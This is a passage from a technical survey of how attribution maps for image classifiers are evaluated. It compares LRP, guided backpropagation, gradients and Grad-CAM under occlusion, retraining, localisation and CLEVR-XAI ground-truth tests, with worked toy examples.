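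Binder and colleagues argue that strong activations tend to dominate a network's output even when its weights are random, so a faithful map should keep marking the same places. The other experiment addresses this argument. Zheng and colleagues took a trained VGG-16 and started the backward pass from either the strongest 10% or the weakest 10% of the non-zero activations in a layer. The two maps clearly differed in how well they aligned with the picture when the pass started in the lower layers, but the difference vanished and both maps approached the original map when it started in the higher layers.

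Strong activations therefore cannot be necessary for the maps to look alike. This weakens the inference from strong activations to unchanged maps, at least for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule. The result doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' theorem, which concerns how much strong and weak units contribute to the output in the forward pass. It also doesn't affect their arguments about skip connections and about pixels that the lower layers ignore.

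The same experiment supports the rank-1 account that Zheng and colleagues set out to replace. They found that two different starting vectors gave different maps after a few layers and the same map after many, as would be expected if each layer mixes the relevance further. Both accounts can be right for the z+ rule, with the alignment theory adding a reason why the common map resembles the picture.

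## Tests by occlusion, object location and known ground truth

A map that resembles the photograph may still mark the pixels that the classifier uses, since classifiers respond to edges and textures too. To test this, researchers remove the marked pixels, compare the map with an outline of the object, or build images in which they already know which pixels matter. Guided backpropagation and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 do much better on some of these tests than on those that change the network's last layers or the class being explained.

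### Removing the highest-ranked regions

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, designed an occlusion test for colour photographs. They divided each picture into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random pixel values, starting with the one that the map ranked highest. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop in the network's output over all the steps:

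$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle .$$

Here *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after *k* replacements, *L* is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all pictures. A ranking that makes the output fall early gets a higher score.

The test used 5,040 pictures from each of three collections: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. It replaced 100 squares in each picture, or 15.7% of the area, and was repeated ten times to reduce the effect of chance. LRP scored highest on all three collections. Deconvnet came second and clearly beat a random order of squares. The gradient came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than the random order.

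In the small network, ranking pixels by the absolute value of the gradient gives a lower AOPC than a random order would average. The gradient for the picture (2, 1) is (3, −5), so *x*₂ ranks first. Setting *x*₂ to zero raises the logit from 1 to 6, and then setting *x*₁ to zero lowers it to 0. The AOPC is therefore (0 − 5 + 1)/3 = −1.33. Removing *x*₁ first gives an AOPC of 1, so a random order would average −0.17.

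Samek and colleagues suggest instead that the gradient did badly on SUN397 because those pictures lie outside the region where training had shaped the network's function, which makes its local slopes unreliable. The same network, trained on MIT Places, classified both scene collections, and on the MIT Places pictures the gradient at first did better than chance. Lost signs cannot explain this difference, because the gradient maps lacked signs in both collections, but they may still have contributed to the gradient's last place.

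The treatment of signs also makes the comparison uneven. For the gradient and Deconvnet, Samek and colleagues combined the three colour channels with a norm, which discards the sign. For LRP they summed the channels and kept the sign, so regions scored as evidence against the class ranked last. The epsilon rule, run with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. With a small ε, the epsilon rule is close to gradient times input. Part of LRP's lead over the gradient may therefore come from multiplying by the input and keeping the sign, neither of which requires a new propagation rule.

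They also measured how well the maps compress, on the assumption that a good map contains little noise. On SUN397, the average JPEG file was 14 kilobytes for LRP, 20 for Deconvnet and 25 for the gradient. File size is weak evidence about the classifier, since a blank map would produce an even smaller file.

Scores from different networks or datasets are hard to compare. When Samek and colleagues tested one network at several stages of its training on CIFAR-10, the AOPC roughly tracked its accuracy. The methods also outperformed chance by a wider margin on ImageNet than on the scene images. A cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so the order of removing squares matters less.

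### What replaces the pixels

An occlusion test replaces pixels with other values, and the choice of values can reverse a ranking. Suppose we replace each pixel of the small network with a blurred value, the two pixels' average of 1.5, instead of zero. Replacing *x*₁ now lowers the logit by 1.5, and replacing *x*₂ lowers it by 2.5.

| Order | Logit at each step, pixels set to 0 | AOPC | Logit at each step, pixels blurred | AOPC |
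|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, then *x*₂ | 1, −1, 0 | 1 | 1, −0.5, −3 | 1.83 |
| *x*₂, then *x*₁ | 1, 6, 0 | −1.33 | 1, −1.5, −3 | 2.17 |

The map that ranks *x*₁ first scores better when pixels are replaced with zeros, but the map that ranks *x*₂ first scores better when they are blurred, even though the network and the two maps are the same. Neither result is an error, because the value of *x*₂ gives a lower logit than a black pixel would but a higher one than a brighter pixel would.

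In photographs, different replacements also remove different kinds of evidence. Blurring removes fine texture but leaves the average colour, so it hardly changes a clear sky. If a network recognises beaches by their blue sky, a map that correctly marks the sky will score poorly when the test uses blurring. A grey square removes the colour too, but it adds four sharp edges, and random pixel values add a texture that no photograph contains. The output may then fall because the network was not trained on such pictures, rather than because the evidence it used was removed.

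### Blurred patches

Binder and colleagues chose blurring for their occlusion test because it preserves the colours and produces less unusual pictures than random values do. They used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures and three trained networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each map, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest average relevance and tracked the softmax probability. They ran the test with regions of 8 × 8 and 15 × 15 pixels. Thirty such regions cover at most about 4% and 13%, respectively, of a 224 × 224 pixel picture.

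Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This result led Binder and colleagues to question the randomisation test.

In one LRP variant, β depends on the unit. If a unit's positive contributions add up to *P* and its negative ones to −*N*, the variant sets β/(1 + β) equal to *N*/*P*, which gives

$$\beta = \frac{N}{P-N}, \qquad \alpha = 1+\beta = \frac{P}{P-N} .$$

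The published solution has a sign that would make the denominator *P* + *N*, which is probably an error. With that denominator, β would stay below one half for every active unit without a bias, and the ceiling of 3 that Binder and colleagues impose would never apply.

Substituting these values into the alpha-beta rule gives every input its contribution divided by *P* − *N*, the unit's total input. The variant is therefore identical to the z-rule below the ceiling. Unit 1 of the small network has *P* = 2 and *N* = 1, so β is 1 and the multipliers are 2 and −1, as before. The ceiling takes effect when the negative contributions exceed three quarters of the positive ones. For contributions of 100 and −99, it reduces the multipliers from 100 and −99 to 4 and −3. In a ReLU network without biases, the ceiling is the only difference between the variant and gradient times input.

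The good result for guided backpropagation is compatible with its failure to respond to the class, because the test uses one map per picture and does not check whether a map for another class would have done just as well. Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, and blurring its edges and texture is likely to lower the score of whichever class the network predicted. Guided backpropagation marks edges and texture, so the choice of blurring may favour it. An edge detector would have been a useful comparison, but neither occlusion study included one.

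Averaging over regions may also affect the ranking, because positive and negative values within a region partly cancel if the map keeps its signs. A gradient whose sign changes from pixel to pixel may then produce an almost random ranking of the regions, even if its individual values are correct.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurred pictures are partly implausible and that other modifications would give different measurements. They still prefer the test to randomising weights because it leaves the trained network unchanged.

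### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with unfamiliar pictures is to train the network on them. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a test by Hooker and colleagues, researchers replace the pixels rated most relevant in every training picture with the average colour and retrain the model. The more its accuracy falls compared with random removal, the better the map scores. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) reports that the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better on this test than a random ranking.

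This contradicts the blurred-patch result for guided backpropagation, but the two tests measure different things. Suppose each picture has four pixels. The first two are identical copies of the same clue to the class, the other two are noise, and the trained network uses only the first. A correct map marks only that pixel. Removing it reduces the original network's accuracy to chance, so the map does well in an ordinary occlusion test. But a network retrained without the first pixel learns to use the second, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the correct map does badly. A map that marks both copies does well after retraining, even though the original network never used the second pixel.

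Retraining therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the pictures, not which information the original network used. This difference matters because photographs contain many overlapping clues. Arras and colleagues similarly object that the test evaluates a different model from the one people want to explain.

The positions of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. Guided backpropagation tends to mark outlines, and replacing an outline with the average colour leaves a gap in the shape of the object, which a retrained network could learn to recognise. Random removal scatters the gaps, so they form no such shape. A sharp map could therefore score worse than random removal because it follows the object closely.

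### One object per picture

Location tests change neither the picture nor the network. In a common version, researchers score the overlap between a map's brightest pixels and a hand-drawn box around the object. This penalises a map for leaving out parts of the object that the classifier ignores. If a network recognises cars by their wheels and the wheels fill a fifth of the box, a map that correctly highlights the wheels and nothing else scores 0.2.

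As with the brain tumour scans, the classifier may also use the object's surroundings. Arras and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers failed to recognise a cow on a beach and labelled an empty green hillside "herd of sheep".

Sixt and colleagues noted that pictures with a single object also hide a method's failure to respond to the class. A method that always divides its relevance equally among the objects would get a perfect score on these pictures, but in a picture of a cat and a dog, only half of its relevance would fall inside the correct box. Researchers also usually explain only the predicted class, so they don't compare maps of the same picture for different classes.

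Arras and colleagues, by contrast, find it unsurprising that the maps for different classes look alike, because a network trained on single objects detects all the important features in the picture and only its last layers combine these into class scores. They consider class-specific maps a "slightly overstated goal" for such networks. However, even though the classes share most of the computation, the last layers determine how much each feature counts for each class. A map that leaves this out cannot explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

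Composite LRP partly addressed this problem. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the version that Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested uses the z-rule in the fully connected layers and the z+ rule in the convolutional layers. Unlike the z+ rule alone, it produced maps that changed with the class. As in the randomisation tests, though, the upper layers can only brighten or darken whole areas of the map. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid, there are 64 such areas. This limitation would not lower the score on a location test, which measures where the relevance falls and not whether it marks the right features.

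### Pictures with a known answer

To avoid these problems, Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of computer-generated pictures with questions about them. Each of the 10,000 pictures shows 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface, in random positions and often partly hidden. The objects differ in colour, material, size and shape. A typical question is what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The program that generates the questions also records which object each one concerns, so the researchers know which object should receive the relevance.

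The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones, which may involve counting, comparing or locating several objects. The network is a relation network with 12 layers. Four convolutional layers process the picture, and a separate recurrent network turns the question into a vector. The remaining layers use this vector to compare pairs of positions in the picture and choose one of 28 answers. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

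Arras and colleagues used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. If an image has four pixels with relevances (6, 1, 2, 1) and the object covers the first two, the mass accuracy is 7/10. The two highest values belong to the first and third pixels, so the rank accuracy is 1/2. A map can score well on both measures without covering the whole object evenly.

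These are the average scores for questions that the network answered correctly. Large objects are those with more than 1,000 pixels, and the complex questions exclude counting.

| Method | Mass, simple | Rank, simple | Mass, large objects | Mass on any object, simple | Mass, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
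| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

LRP and excitation backpropagation came first and second on nearly every measure, and Deconvnet was always close to the bottom. Guided backpropagation had higher mass accuracy than the gradient over all simple questions, but lower mass accuracy for large objects (0.76 against 0.82). Grad-CAM came last on most measures, although it had been among the best methods in the pointing game. Its maps are coarse and spill over the edges of small objects, which has little effect in the pointing game because only the highest point counts.

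A question about shape might be answered partly from an object's shadow or outline, which would make the masks too narrow. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with questions about colour, since an object's colour can only be seen on the object itself. Mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.87 for LRP and from 0.58 to 0.64 for guided backpropagation. The scores also rose when the network was more confident, and LRP's mass accuracy was 0.90 for answers with a probability above 0.99999.

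Neither this benchmark of ten methods nor the blurring test by Binder and colleagues included PatternAttribution. The evidence for it remains the image-degradation test by its own developers and the later test on linear classifiers.

### The settings behind the scores

In this table, "LRP" refers to the best of several combinations of rules that Arras and colleagues tried. It uses α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer and the zᴮ-rule for the pixels, which is the configuration that Deep Taylor decomposition prescribes. What they call excitation backpropagation differs only in using α = 1 and β = 0 for the pixels as well, so the whole difference between 0.85 and 0.80 comes from the rule in the first layer.

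Composites, which the developers of LRP recommend for ordinary image classifiers, did no better here. Using the epsilon rule in the last three layers gave equal or slightly worse results, and using it in all the fully connected layers gave consistently worse ones. Using it in every layer gave very poor results.

The other methods were just as sensitive to their settings. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 when the picture faded in from the average colour of the training images, but only 0.27 when it faded in from black. Guided backpropagation scored about 0.10 higher when it rectified the signal at every ReLU than when it did so only in the convolutional layers. Deconvnet did worse with rectification at every ReLU than with rectification only in the convolutional layers, and its accuracy fell close to zero.

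Arras and colleagues chose all these settings using the same simple questions and masks they used to score the methods. They say so, and present the results as each method's best performance. Someone with an ordinary photograph has no mask for choosing the settings, and may get much worse maps from the same methods.

How the colour channels are combined also matters. Squaring the values and adding them up gave the best results for mass accuracy. Squaring gives the brightest pixels more weight, so a map with 3 units of relevance on the object and 1 outside has a mass accuracy of 0.9 instead of 0.75. It also counts evidence against the answer as evidence for it, unless the negative values are removed first.

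Preprocessing probably lowered the score of gradient times input. The pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so the grey background was well above zero and could receive relevance. Arras and colleagues expect that subtracting the average would have brought the background close to zero and raised the score, without explaining the network any better.

### The same map for a wrong answer

The success of α = 1, β = 0 seems to contradict the finding that its maps hardly depend on the last layers. To test whether this problem occurs only in much deeper networks, as Arras and colleagues had suggested, Sixt and Landgraf trained their own relation network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, close to the original's 93.3%. They computed 1,000 maps for the correct answer and compared each with a map for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and with a map for the correct answer to a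 different question about the same picture.

The maps highlighted other regions when the question changed but looked the same when the answer was wrong. Sixt and Landgraf scaled the maps to run from 0 to 1 and found about ten times as many pixels with a difference close to 1 when they changed the question as when they changed the answer.

They trace this to the structure of the network. The convolutional layers end in an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of positions, and the network attaches the question to every pair before the fully connected layers process it. Changing the question therefore changes the activations in those layers, and with them the proportions in which LRP divides relevance. Changing the answer changes only the logit where the relevance starts, and repeated mixing removes most traces of that starting point as the relevance moves back toward the input. Because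 the benchmark varies only the question, a method can score well by following the activations, whether or not it responds to the answer.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the methods than the photograph of the cat and the dog. Evidence for both "cube" and "sphere" should lie on the object the question is about, so even an ideal method would place most of the relevance there for either answer. The relevance should differ within the object, for example between its corners and its rounded edges, but a comparison by eye might miss this.

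The CLEVR-XAI scores show that LRP and excitation backpropagation can find the object a question refers to, which helps in checking whether the network used the right part of the image, but they don't show that these methods can explain the answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained only the last layers to give different answers, the maps would stay the same and so wouldn't reveal the change.
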